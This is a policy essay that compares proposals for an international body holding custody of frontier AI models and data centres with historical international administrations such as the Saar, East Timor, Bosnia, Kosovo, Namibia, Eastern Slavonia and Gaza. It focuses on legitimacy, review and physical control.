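The figures come from a world without a custody body, in which many companies train freely. An effective ban on outside training would lengthen the lag, and theft would shorten it. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score in private well before they release a model, so the true lag may be longer. Even so, a custody body that held the best model and left everyone else free to train would probably be less than a year ahead.

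International organisations rarely move at that pace. The IAEA's board authorised a reserve of reactor fuel in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July. The last shipment of uranium arrived in December 2019, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which Forethought models its project, was much quicker. Its first members signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the American law that started the process. Forethought credits this speed partly to the small number of negotiators and partly to their leaving the hardest questions for a later treaty. But two years is still several times the lag between the best open models and the frontier. The history of territorial administration offers little guidance here, because no administrator had to govern a place that changed so fast.

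### People and property

The inhabitants of a territory can have a right to self-determination, and several administrations ended with a vote in which they exercised it. Neither a data centre nor its users as a group have such a right. A custody body would therefore avoid the most serious moral objection to territorial administration, which is that outsiders deny local people self-government. Penatzer argues that local people bear the burden of the stability it brings for this reason. In Danzig, the League's High Commissioner overruled the city's parliament more than sixty times, which Nazi propagandists exploited.

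The Saarlanders' vote in 1935 settled who should govern them in a way that a League of Nations decision alone could not have. The people whom frontier AI affects live everywhere, most of them in countries that would have little or no say in the custody body, and no comparable vote could show that they accepted the body's control.

Property is a problem mainly for control of AI, not for governing territory. Territorial administrations took over public authority without needing to own the land or the industry. In the Saar, the League governed while France owned the mines. A custody body would take control of the data centre itself from the company that owns it. Forethought explains that the American government was in a much stronger position with satellites, because it had developed much of the technology and no one else in the country had launchers.

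A custody body might find it easier to obtain legal title to a data centre than to secure its engineers, and without them it could not use the machines well. Forethought's plan to hire the companies would solve this problem much as the UN did in Cambodia, where it left the ministries at work. But the plan would make the custody body dependent on the people it is meant to control.

### The strength of the host

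A common objection is that the administered territories were weak or belonged to defeated states, while the likely hosts of frontier AI are great powers. This is mostly true of the cases in the first section's table, where seven of the twelve fit the description. Germany lost the Saar and Danzig, and Italy lost Trieste, after defeat in world wars. Yugoslavia accepted the plan for Kosovo while it was being bombed, and war had wrecked Cambodia, Bosnia and Gaza.

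The other five cases fit less well. Croatia had just retaken most of its Serb-held land by force when it accepted a UN administration in Eastern Slavonia, and it expected to get the region back. The Netherlands gave up West New Guinea and Indonesia gave up East Timor, though neither state had been defeated. The remaining two entries concern Namibia, which was controlled by South Africa, the strongest military power in the region. South Africa refused to accept the UN's council and let the transition mission in only after agreeing to Namibia's independence.

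A more accurate objection is that no undefeated great power has ever hosted an international administration, and that undefeated lesser states accepted one only when they were already leaving the territory or expected to gain it. The older cases that Penatzer describes also fit this. China was too weak to refuse the settlement that foreign powers, eventually nineteen of them, ran in Shanghai.

The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing capacity, have not lost a war over AI, and neither is trying to give it up. The latest Forethought plan deals with this by compromise, giving the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone, but letting the founders decrypt the model weights only if two-thirds of them agree. The territorial cases offer no direct evidence on whether such a safeguard would restrain a host with the data centres, the engineers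 and an army nearby. A site in a small neutral country would be closer to those cases, but the great powers would then have to send their best chips abroad.

### Four other models

Writers on AI more often look to the IAEA, CERN, Intelsat or Euratom than to the Saar. One way to compare these bodies is by whether each held something its strongest members badly wanted.

The IAEA mostly does not hold nuclear material. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would store and guard it. The IAEA that began work in 1957 instead sets standards, inspects, and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, while the material stays with its owners. Belfield defends the agency's record against critics who call it a failure, and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it, but that record is of inspecting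 material rather than holding it. The fuel reserve in Kazakhstan is an exception, since the IAEA owns the uranium. The reserve is for countries that cannot buy fuel any other way, and the nuclear powers do not need it. The IAEA also promised that it would not disrupt the commercial market.

CERN is a good precedent for sharing the cost of research, since its members wanted particle-physics machines enough to pay for them together. But its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so no member gains much by shutting out another. That makes it a poor precedent for guarding something dangerous.

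Intelsat comes closer. Its satellites were commercially valuable, and the United States wanted them as a victory over the Soviet Union. But the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system, and Forethought notes that armed forces set up separate satellites of their own. The United States had thus shared the technology without giving up control of it. A new treaty in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and made it easier for members to build rival systems. Intelsat then faced growing competition, and its members privatised it in 2001.

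Euratom, the European nuclear community, went furthest in its formal powers. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* describes a dispute among the six founding states between 1955 and 1957 over whether Euratom should own their nuclear material. France called ownership non-negotiable, mainly to keep West Germany from building an independent nuclear industry. West Germany resisted, and the six agreed in February 1957 that Euratom would own only "special" fissile material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium.

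Even this ownership is limited. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives those who properly hold the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards and a few other duties. The Community owns only material under those safeguards, which do not cover material that a state is turning into weapons, so France could support common ownership and still build a bomb.

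None of the four bodies took from a strong state something the state wanted and could have kept. The territorial administrations came slightly closer to doing so. France was a leading member of the League and wanted the Saar, yet it left the territory under League rule for fifteen years and accepted a vote that went to Germany. In most of the other cases, the strongest members wanted order in the territory rather than possession of it.

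### Which lessons could transfer

A lesson can carry over to AI if its mechanism needs only an organisation, the states behind it and a site that the organisation does not fully control, whether or not anyone lives there. For example, South Africa could keep the UN's council out of Namibia because South African forces and officials were there. A government whose police guard a data centre, and whose grid supplies it, could do the same to a custody body. Administrators who relied on local officials learned much of what they knew about their territory from them, and a custody body would rely on engineers to explain what a training run was doing. A disagreement left Bosnia without a High Representative, and a similar one could just as easily leave a custody body without a director.

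Lessons about keeping a disputed asset from rivals apply to compute, as long as the body with custody of the chips knows where they are, but not to model weights that someone has already copied. Lessons about holding elections, rebuilding courts or preparing a people for self-government are of no use in a data centre. The administrations' timetables, which ran from months to decades, are no guide either.

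The failures are also more informative than the successes, because a country hosting frontier AI would be strong. The United States or China could keep a custody body out of its own data centres far more easily than South Africa kept the UN out of Namibia. The success in Eastern Slavonia is weaker evidence, because Croatia wanted the UN to finish its work and hand the region over, whereas a country hosting frontier AI might want the custody body to fail.

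## Legitimacy: consent, representation and review

Besides a host state that wants it to succeed, an administrator needs what writers on these missions usually call legitimacy, which covers three things. Legal authority means the administrator has a valid mandate for what it does. Acceptance means the people it governs regard its rule as rightful, or at least go along with it. Answerability means someone outside the administration can examine its decisions, and can overturn them or make it pay compensation for the harm they cause.

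A body can have one of these without the others. When the UN took over East Timor in 1999, it had full legal authority, while the National Council of Timorese Resistance, the movement most Timorese followed, had no legal power. In Danzig, the city and Poland could both appeal to the League's Council against the High Commissioner's rulings, so he was answerable, but most Danzigers never accepted their separation from Germany. Bosnia's constitution had legal force and little else when it began. Negotiators agreed it at Dayton, Ohio, as part of the peace treaty, without involving Bosnia's citizens. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, noted in its *Opinion on the Constitutional Situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2005) that nobody had ever officially published the constitution in the country's own languages.

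### East Timor: power first, elections later

Under Resolution 1272, the UN mission in East Timor held all powers of government. In practice, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello held these powers alone. Kondoch, in *The United Nations Administration of East Timor*, says the range of responsibilities given to this mission and the one in Kosovo was unprecedented in UN peacekeeping. The Timorese had voted for independence in August 1999 by more than three to one, but they had no vote on who would govern them during the transition.

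Vieira de Mello shared his power in stages. In December 1999 he set up a National Consultative Council of eleven Timorese and four UN officials, which could only advise him. Timorese leaders complained that this gave them too little say in decisions. In 2000 he replaced it with a larger National Council, appointing only Timorese members, and formed a cabinet in which Timorese and foreigners at first held four posts each. Voters elected a constituent assembly in August 2001, and an all-Timorese cabinet took office the next month. The assembly wrote a constitution, and East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002. For the first 22 months nobody in the government had won an election, and Vieira de Mello kept final authority until independence.

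The best-known critic of this arrangement was Jarat Chopra, who published the article *Building State Failure in East Timor* in 2002. He ran the mission's Office of District Administration and quit four months into a two-year appointment. Riley (2000), in *Selfish bureaucrats ruining East Timor, says ex-UN planner*, reported that he accused senior UN officials of putting their careers ahead of the territory in a way that "borders on criminal negligence". His anger came from a disagreement about who should hold power. The mission had planned to give political authority to administrators in the districts, and Chopra thought that outsiders should work to make themselves unnecessary as soon as possible. Chopra (2001), in *The UN and East Timor*, wrote that the plan failed amid accusations of power-grabbing, and that the Timorese suffered for it.

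Chopra had lost an internal fight, so his account of his colleagues' motives calls for some caution. His complaint about the structure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on their motives. He had acknowledged in 2000 that the mission had advantages few others have had: Indonesia's forces had left completely, foreign troops could keep order, the population welcomed the UN, and the UN could negotiate with a single partner, the resistance council. If an administrator was slow to share power under those conditions, administrators in harder conditions will probably be slower.

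UN officials saw the mission differently. Smith and Dee's book, which draws on Smith's service in East Timor, presents it as designed to work in partnership with the Timorese, and both Vieira de Mello and the independence leader Xanana Gusmão wrote forewords. There was also a practical reason to delay the handover of power. Before an election, nobody could show whom the Timorese leaders represented, and an early handover would have favoured the resistance council over its rivals. The 2001 vote gives this argument some support, since Fretilin, which had left the council the year before, won 55 of the 88 seats.

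In the spring of 2006 the new state of East Timor nearly broke apart. The government had dismissed almost 600 soldiers after a protest, and army and police units fought in the capital. Dozens of people died, about 150,000 fled their homes, and foreign troops returned. Cunliffe (2006), in *East Timor*, blamed outside nation-building, which he thought had wrecked other societies too.

The crisis shows that a lawful mandate, a free election and an orderly handover were not enough to produce a stable state. It is much weaker evidence that the UN's way of governing caused the breakdown. Both the army and the police dated from the UN period, which supports Cunliffe's argument. But an elected Timorese government had commanded them for four years and made the decision that set off the violence. By then the UN had reduced its presence to a small political mission whose mandate was about to expire,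 so the events fit the opposite complaint equally well, that the outsiders left too early.

### Bosnia and the Bonn powers

Nobody seriously disputed the UN's legal right to govern East Timor, but people did dispute the High Representative's right to govern Bosnia. *Bosnia reclaiming local power from international authority* points out that the annex of the Dayton agreement that created his office in 1995 is full of verbs such as "monitor", "co-ordinate" and "facilitate". The same annex made him the final authority on interpreting the agreement's civilian provisions. For two years he gave almost no binding orders, while wartime leaders obstructed the new institutions and kept refugees from going home.

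This changed in December 1997, when the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and organisations that oversees the agreement, met in Bonn. It welcomed the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions under his authority to interpret the agreement. His power to impose laws and dismiss officials, known as the Bonn powers, therefore rests on his own reading of his mandate and its endorsement by a group of mostly foreign governments. The Venice Commission called the reading extensive but did not treat the powers as void. Republika Srpska is the mainly Serb entity that makes up about half of Bosnia, and its government (2018) has called the powers "legally fictitious".

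Knaus and Martin (2003), in *Travails of the European Raj*, counted 31 uses of the powers in 1998, 54 decisions in 2001 and 153 in 2002. They also wrote that each High Representative used the powers more often than the last, with monthly averages of about four under Carlos Westendorp, twelve under Wolfgang Petritsch and fourteen under Paddy Ashdown. The rise was uneven, since the 54 decisions in 2001, in the middle of Petritsch's term, average fewer than five a month. By the end of 2002 the High Representatives had dismissed more than a hundred people. On 30 June 2004 Ashdown dismissed 60 elected politicians, according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center. He held them responsible for the Bosnian Serbs' failure to help arrest the war crimes suspect Radovan Karadžić.

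Knaus and Martin, who ran the European Stability Initiative, a research institute in Berlin and Sarajevo, compared the High Representative's rule in Bosnia to the East India Company's rule in India. They argued that his powers grew each time the emergency that justified them was redefined. In 1997 the emergency was armed gangs and broadcasts that incited violence against peacekeepers. Once these had faded, it became the nationalist parties, and when those parties lost office, it became corruption, poor tax collection and slow courts. Nobody outside his office could declare the emergency over. He answered to a council of foreign ministries that he chaired, and his office normally drafted the council's report.

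Some of the High Representative's removals of officials in Bosnia are hard to defend. In 1999 Petritsch dismissed Mile Marčeta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees to return and whom Croat extremists had beaten for it. In the written decision, Petritsch praised Marčeta's contribution but removed him because the attack and continuing threats kept him from doing his job. In 2000 the High Representative's office introduced a procedure for removing corrupt judges. It required evidence, and in two years only six judges and prosecutors lost their posts. The office then made every judge and prosecutor in the country resign and reapply, including those to whom it had promised life tenure. The Council of Europe objected that this was disciplinary action without the usual safeguards.

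Knaus and Martin thought an administrator should have emergency powers, modelled on those of the dictators of the Roman republic, whom the Senate appointed for a named task and for at most six months. From this model they concluded that the emergency must consist of facts others can verify, such as an armed militia, and that someone other than the holder of the powers must decide when it has ended. They also wanted an independent commission to review every past dismissal and imposed law.

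In *Letter to the Guardian*, Braithwaite, the communications director of the High Representative's office, called the comparison with India "preposterous". He pointed to the ruin the war had left and to the many Bosnians who had begged outsiders to intervene. The stronger reply is that Bosnia's own institutions were prone to deadlock. The constitution lets the representatives of each of the three main peoples (Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats) block decisions, and the Venice Commission found that their politicians tended to be unable or unwilling to agree on most matters. It credited the laws imposed by the High Representative with establishing freedom of movement across the country and helping refugees to return. More than 25 years after the war, *The High Representative in Bosnia-Herzegovina* (2022) still blamed the failure of democratic institutions on the three groups' lack of cooperation.

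But the High Representative's powers also caused some of the deadlock they were meant to break. A politician who knows that the High Representative will impose an unpopular law has little reason to vote for it. In 2000 one Bosnian party stated in writing that it would join the government only if the High Representative's office agreed to penalise anyone who obstructed change. When a Sarajevo magazine called for a full protectorate, Petritsch, the High Representative, refused. In his reply that year, which Gilbert quotes in *Limits of Foreign Authority*, he conceded that even his limited powers had led to "a certain culture of dependency".

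It is hard to establish how far Bosnians accepted the arrangement. Perry (2003), in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, took the lack of protest against imposed laws and dismissals as a sign of tacit agreement. But silence is poor evidence when the official people might criticise can end their careers, and Knaus and Martin report that hardly a judge dared to speak up after the first suspensions. Transitions Online's *Dubious Democracy by Fiat* criticised the conspicuous absence of Bosnians from the debate about their own government. The Venice Commission sent delegates to ask for people's views. In the Federation, the entity where most Bosniaks and Croats live, the delegates heard general agreement that the powers had been indispensable, though some people wanted to phase them out. In Republika Srpska, attitudes ranged from critical to strongly hostile, and the entity's president gave the delegates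 a thick file of alleged human rights violations.

The commission found that the powers had benefited the country but were fundamentally incompatible with its democracy and sovereignty, and became harder to justify every year. It distinguished between imposed laws and dismissals of officials. Bosnia's Constitutional Court could strike down an imposed law for its content, though it would not review whether the High Representative had needed to impose it. Dismissed officials had no right of appeal and were banned from public office indefinitely. The commission advised phasing out the powers and, until then, requiring an independent panel of lawyers to consent to each dismissal.

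In *Speech by the High Representative and European Union Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*, Ashdown told Bosnia's parliament that he largely agreed. The powers nevertheless outlasted him, and in 2026 the governments supporting the office were arguing over who should hold them next.

### Immunity and review in Kosovo

Bosnia's court could at least examine the laws, but the inhabitants of Kosovo had no court that could hear a complaint against the UN mission that governed them from 1999 to 2008. A 1946 treaty protects the UN from lawsuits in national courts, so that governments that dislike a UN operation cannot harass it through their own judges. This protection was designed for an organisation working inside other people's states, but in Kosovo it also covered the UN when it was acting as the government.

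The same treaty obliges the UN to offer another way to settle private claims, such as those for injury. *Toxic Injustice* (2022), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and the Roma movement Opre Roma Kosovo, explains that the UN's Office of Legal Affairs in New York usually decides these claims. The lawyers who defend the UN therefore also judge claims against it, and they do not publish their decisions. A separate claims commission for Kosovo, which the UN had planned for 2000, seems never to have existed.

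Two other bodies were supposed to review complaints against the UN mission in Kosovo. An Ombudsperson began reviewing abuses of authority in 2000, but in 2006 the mission took away the Ombudsperson's power to investigate international institutions, including the mission itself. The Venice Commission had already criticised the lack of any effective remedy, and that same year the mission created the Human Rights Advisory Panel. The panel's three independent members could examine complaints, hold hearings and publish findings, but they could only make recommendations to the mission.

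The Human Rights Advisory Panel closed 527 cases and found violations in 83 of the last 88, according to IntelliNews' *Human rights panel slams violations by UN mission in Kosovo*. Many of these violations concerned the mission's failure to investigate crimes properly. The Panel's *Annual report 2014* recorded that the UN was still refusing to pay financial compensation to anyone whose rights the mission had violated.

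The Panel's most important case concerned lead poisoning. In 1999 attackers drove thousands of Roma, including members of two related minorities, the Ashkali and Egyptians, from their neighbourhood in Mitrovica. The UN mission housed about 600 of them in camps near a smelter and its mining waste. The camps were meant to last 45 to 90 days, but the last one closed in 2013. A UN expert told Euronews (2019) that poisoning among the residents was reported as early as 1999, and that the UN began to protect its own peacekeepers in 2000 but did nothing for the residents until 2006.

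Society for Threatened Peoples' *Letter to the Secretary General regarding his statement* (2017) cites tests of 66 hair samples, most of which contained between 200 and 1,200 micrograms of lead per gram, when the normal level is below one. These figures come from a group campaigning for the victims, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also found dangerous levels of lead in the blood of nearly all the children who grew up in the camps.

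The residents' attempt to obtain redress took ten years. In February 2006, 122 of them filed claims with the Office of Legal Affairs, which told them for years that it was reviewing a complex matter. In 2008 a group also brought the case to the Panel. The mission objected that the Panel could not hear it while the claims in New York were pending, but the Panel disagreed. In October 2009 the mission changed the Panel's rules to exclude any complaint that might ever fall under the claims process, and barred new complaints after March 2010. The Panel then had to dismiss the case. The Office of Legal Affairs rejected the claims in July 2011, after the deadline for new complaints to the Panel had passed. In a two-page letter, it argued that the claims concerned how the mission had carried out its mandate and were not private disputes.

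The Panel reopened the case anyway in 2012, but the mission did not comment on its substance until December 2014. In February 2016 the Panel found that the mission had violated the right to life of the 138 complainants, subjected them to inhuman treatment and discriminated against them as members of a minority. It recommended a public apology and adequate compensation (Human Rights Advisory Panel, 2016).

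The complainants received neither an apology nor compensation. The head of the mission expressed regret and replied that the UN had already assessed compensation through its claims process, although that process had rejected the claims without deciding whether the UN owed anything. Senior UN officials drafted an apology in late 2016, according to press reports cited in *Toxic Injustice*, but the UN's lawyers objected to anything that might admit responsibility. In May 2017 Secretary-General António Guterres instead announced a trust fund for community projects, which UN Peacekeeping said would address the most pressing needs of the most vulnerable. The fund might have helped more people than individual payments, but it depended on voluntary contributions. UN News' *UN must provide redress for minorities placed in toxic Kosovo camps* (2019) reported a UN expert's finding that no member state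 had contributed. By 2022 the fund had received a single contribution of $10,000, equivalent to about $72 per complainant.

Eight years after the Panel's opinion, Civil Rights Defenders' *The situation of lead-poisoned Roma communities in Mitrovica, Kosovo, must be resolved* stated that the victims still had no compensation. The Panel's members had already written in 2016, in a final report quoted by Prishtina Insight, that the complainants had been "victimized twice", the second time by trusting the Panel. The head of the mission welcomed that report, and UNMIK's *SRSG's statement to the press* correctly described the Panel as an advisory body, a status that allowed the UN to ignore it.

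### Whom a custody body would govern

A custody body's decisions would bind or affect many people. Member states would have consented most clearly, by choosing to sign the treaty. Their citizens would have consented only through their governments, and the companies whose machines the body took over might not have consented at all.

Most plans for custody would stop non-members from training frontier AI, or punish them for doing so, although they never agreed to the rule. Forethought proposes offering non-members that comply, which it calls countries "in good standing", profits, access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A government that took this offer to avoid exclusion from AI-related trade would have consented in a sense, much as some of the parties behind the territorial administrations did when the alternative was worse.

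The custody body would govern its staff more closely than anyone else. Its engineers would live under strict security rules, and as employees of an international organisation they would usually be unable to sue it in a national court. Users would depend on it for access to the models. A hospital or small country that had built its services around a model could lose it through a decision made abroad and might never learn why. People who had never used the models could also suffer, for example if someone stole the weights and used them in an attack. Their position would most resemble that of the Roma in the camps, because they would be harmed by the body's carelessness despite having no relationship with it.

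Acceptance also matters for practical reasons, though the groups that could do the most damage by withholding it are different from those in a territory. Engineers can resign, and a non-member with enough chips can train its own model or try to steal one. Ordinary users have much less power to resist, and a custody body could survive their resentment for a long time. It is therefore most necessary to make the body answerable to groups like ordinary users, whose acceptance it could most easily do without.

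### What review would have to include

The treaty would probably give a custody body the immunity that international organisations normally have, and there would be a good argument for it, because the host state's courts could otherwise order the body to hand over a model. Some other form of review would then have to replace the courts, and Kosovo shows how that can fail. The mission could rewrite the Panel's jurisdiction in the middle of a case, so a custody body's treaty should set the reviewer's powers and prevent the body from changing them. The Panel could only make recommendations, so the reviewer's decisions should be binding. The trust fund relied on donations, so compensation should come from mandatory contributions by members. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Opre Roma Kosovo recommend much the same for the UN, including independent claims commissions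 with binding powers.

States may well refuse such terms. The lead-poisoning case involved 138 complainants with well-documented injuries, and the UN still would not pay. Harm from a stolen or badly tested model could reach millions of people and would be harder to trace, so governments would fear having to pay for it. A cap on liability or an insurance fund might make binding review acceptable to them, but some victims would receive less than they lost.

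Speed is a second difficulty. The Venice Commission wanted independent lawyers to approve each dismissal in advance, which is reasonable when a decision can wait a few weeks. A body that believes a training run has become dangerous cannot wait that long. The Roman model suits this case better, because the body could order the switch-off at once and the order would lapse after a few days unless a panel confirmed it. Secrecy need not rule this out, since the commission faced the same problem with confidential files in Bosnia and suggested that the panel might consist of international experts.

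The condition that an emergency must be verifiable is harder to apply. A limit on the number of operations in a training run is fairly easy to check, while a power to stop anything "dangerous" could grow as the Bonn powers did when their target became "corruption". But better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained within any fixed limit, so somebody has to be able to lower it. In Bosnia the shifting justifications looked like an excuse for keeping power. A custody body would sometimes have a sound technical reason to widen its own reach, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an excuse. One remedy is for the body's experts only to propose a new limit, as in the MIRI draft, and for the member states to decide on it.

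### A small club or universal membership

Forethought calls its choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give more than one country a say over AGI. That say would be narrow. Equity determines votes, and the US would hold 52%, while the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Investors could buy another 23%, although companies among them would have no vote. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, half in equal shares and half by population.

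Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, would get about 0.2% from that reserve. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the models or whether to release the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, so if they agreed, they could make even these decisions without anyone else's votes.

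The alternative is a body open to every state and perhaps led by the UN. Forethought concedes that such a body would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the risk of a race or a war. But it objects that the body would be less feasible, that authoritarian governments would demand concessions, and that the Security Council could reach a stalemate. Stalemate is less of a danger for a body like the IAEA, which has nearly universal membership and its own board, than for one that answers to the Council.

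The territorial record supports the claim that universal membership strengthens an administration's legal authority, but not that it makes the administration more answerable. The UN's missions had firmer legal authority than the High Representative, whose strongest powers came from a conference of selected governments. Yet almost every state belonged to the UN, and its members neither pressed it to pay the lead-poisoned Roma nor put money in the fund. Wide membership did not by itself bring acceptance either. The Timorese welcomed the UN largely because it was going to give them the independence they had voted for, and many Bosnian Serbs rejected the High Representative because he was overriding their own leaders.

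Membership matters more for international control of AI than it did in Bosnia or Kosovo, because the controlling body would also govern states that are not members. A body with few members could partly make up for this by opening its review to everyone. Non-members could help choose the reviewers and bring complaints to them, even without a vote on what the body built. The founders would give up some freedom, but much less than if they shared control of the models. Bosnia and Kosovo offer no precedent for this, because the administrators in both places kept the reviewers weak.

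The club could also expand later. Forethought describes its treaty as interim. Members would replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's second treaty did spread power more widely, but by then its other members could threaten to build their own satellites. If the founders of an AGI project already had AGI when the talks began, outside countries would have nothing comparable to bargain with.

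## Legal authority without physical control

A fair treaty and an independent reviewer would be of little use to a custody body that could not get into its own data centres. Besides the legal right to govern, an administrator needs physical control, which is the ability to enter a place, guard it against others and stop what is happening there. Stopping something in a data centre means switching off the chips, while in a territory it might mean disarming a militia or closing a ministry.

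A vote can create legal authority quickly, but physical control requires soldiers, keys, supplies and usually the cooperation of whoever already holds the place. In Namibia, South Africa refused to cooperate for more than twenty years. In Eastern Slavonia, the local Serb authorities gave up control. In Gaza, Israel and Hamas each hold territory, and each is waiting for the other to yield first.

### Namibia

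In 1967 the UN General Assembly set up a council of eleven member states to govern Namibia. The council had an office in New York but could not enter the country. In 1968 its members travelled as far as Zambia, but South Africa refused to let their aircraft land in Namibia. The General Assembly had no troops to send against the soldiers, police and civil servants that South Africa had throughout the territory.

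The council's legal position improved further in 1971, when the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa was in Namibia illegally and had to leave, and that other states must not treat its acts there as valid. But the court made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, which in effect accepted that South Africa was running the country. Without the exception, the inhabitants would have suffered from a rule meant to protect them.

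The council used the few powers it could exercise from a distance. It issued travel documents and represented Namibia in international organisations. In 1974 it decreed that nobody could extract or export the country's natural resources without its permission. Mining companies kept shipping uranium because the council relied on importing countries to enforce the decree, and they did not. In 1987 the council sued the Dutch state and the uranium enrichment company Urenco in a Dutch court, but Namibia became independent before the court ruled.

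Legal authority still had some value. South Africa held its own election in Namibia in 1978, but other governments refused to recognise the result. South Africa never gained legal title to the territory, and when it decided to leave, nobody disputed that Namibia should become independent. But the council's legal authority did little to bring about that decision. In December 1988, South Africa agreed to leave as part of a deal in which Cuba withdrew its troops from neighbouring Angola.

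The UN transition mission that followed had South Africa's consent, but it started work before it had much physical control. On 1 April 1989, its first day, fighters from the independence movement SWAPO crossed the border from Angola. Most of the UN's soldiers had not yet arrived, so the UN had to rely on the South African army, which it had come to send home. Martti Ahtisaari, the UN's Special Representative, let South African units leave their bases to stop the fighters, and more than 300 people died.

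### Eastern Slavonia

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook Krajina, the largest Serb-held part of Croatia, within days, and most of the Serbs there fled. The only part of Croatia still under Serb control was Eastern Slavonia, about 2,600 square kilometres along the Danube on the border with Serbia. Croatian officers were already discussing an attack on it, and foreign governments feared that Serbia, which had not defended Krajina, would fight for a region on its own border.

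In the Erdut Agreement, signed on 12 November 1995, the Croatian government and the local Serbs asked the Security Council to set up a transitional administration and send an international force. The administration would last a year, or up to two if either side requested it. The region was to be demilitarized within 30 days of the force's deployment. Refugees could return, Serbs could stay, and the administration would hold elections before it left. Many local Serbs did not know what their leaders had signed. Peter Galbraith, the American ambassador to Croatia, held meetings in three towns to tell them that the region would become part of Croatia again.

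The UN Secretary-General proposed a force of 9,300 soldiers, but the Council authorised 5,000. At full strength the mission had 4,849 soldiers, 99 military observers and 401 police officers. Belgian and Russian peacekeepers already in the region stayed, and Jordanian and Pakistani mechanised battalions and Ukrainian helicopter gunships joined them. The force was much better armed than most UN missions, and NATO aircraft based nearby could come to its aid.

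Demilitarisation began on 21 May 1996 and finished on schedule a month later. The local Serb army moved most of its heavy weapons to Serbia, which it could not have done if Serbia had wanted it to keep fighting. UN troops took over the Đeletovci oil field from the Scorpions, a Serb paramilitary unit, after a tense but mostly peaceful confrontation.

The UN also had to take charge of the police. It paired a Croat with a Serb in each senior post. The existing force resisted giving up its Yugoslav symbols, so the UN bought uniforms without any state's insignia. Croatia would not pay salaries in Yugoslav dinars and the local officers would not accept Croatian kuna, so the officers received German marks. These compromises gave the UN a police force that worked in both communities before Croatia took command.

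Serb parties won control of several municipalities in the April 1997 local elections. The UN handed over its powers in stages and left on 15 January 1998, two years after the mission began, though 180 UN police officers stayed to monitor the Croatian police.

The force was strong enough to deal with local fighters, though not to defeat either neighbour's army. That strength seems to have mattered, because the UN peacekeepers who had been there since 1992, with a smaller and weaker force and no power to govern, had failed to disarm anyone. But the politics changed at the same time. Croatia was too weak to retake the region in 1992 but clearly able to by 1996, and Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, seems to have cared more about ending international sanctions than about keeping Eastern Slavonia.

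Croatia's threat and Serbia's consent probably made the agreement possible, and the foreign force made it safe to carry out. Serbs who gave up their weapons needed some assurance that Croatian troops would not move in immediately afterwards, and the well-armed force provided it. Its 5,000 soldiers would probably have achieved little if Serbia had told the local army to resist.

The mission was less successful at keeping the population mixed. Tens of thousands of Serbs left during the administration and in the years after, most of them for Serbia. Many were refugees from other parts of Croatia who had to leave the houses they were living in once the Croat owners returned. Others feared harassment or could not find work. The UN had enough control to return the territory peacefully, but it could not assure many Serbs that they would be safe under the Croatian government.

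### Gaza

The Security Council adopted Resolution 2803 on 17 November 2025 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It endorsed the American plan behind the previous month's ceasefire and welcomed the Board of Peace, which President Trump chairs, as a transitional administration. A committee of Palestinian technocrats would run daily services under the Board's supervision. An International Stabilization Force, with troops from willing states, could use "all necessary measures" to carry out its tasks. The authorisation lasts until 31 December 2027 unless the Council decides otherwise. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, could take over from the committee after completing reforms, according to Malvisi (2026), in *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*

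The resolution gave the Board no means of entering the territory without Israel's cooperation. It required the force to work in close consultation with Israel and Egypt. The Israeli army, the force, the United States and the other guarantors of the ceasefire also had to agree on the timetable for Israel's withdrawal. A party with an army in the territory could therefore delay the administration without openly rejecting its mandate.

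A year later, Israel controlled about 60% of Gaza, and some two million Palestinians lived in the rest, where Hamas still governed. The plan links Hamas's phased disarmament to Israel's withdrawal. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted Hamas to disarm completely before any other part of the plan went ahead, according to Associated Press' *International force could enter Gaza in a month* (2026). In July, Hamas had accepted a 15-point roadmap for giving up its weapons and handing over government, UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported, but by the end of November it had done neither.

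The Board told the Security Council in May 2026 that the truce had stalled. According to *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* (Cornwell, 2026), the Board's second report, in November, accused both sides of failing to meet their commitments, and this failure had left the ceasefire in danger of collapse. The Board wrote that "neither party may treat the other's delay as license for its own inaction".

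The report's complaints about Israel show how little force the party in physical control needs to obstruct an administration. According to Lee and Amiri (2026), in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*, Israel had not let the Palestinian committee into Gaza. It had also not decided how Palestinian police would train, deploy and return, which delayed the stabilisation force. Its restrictions on supplies held up preparations for winter, and the Board was still asking for approval to bring in pumps, generators and heavy machinery. Netanyahu replied that his government had made "intensive efforts" to let in aid, and he blamed Hamas for the slow progress (Lee and Magdy, 2026, *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments*).

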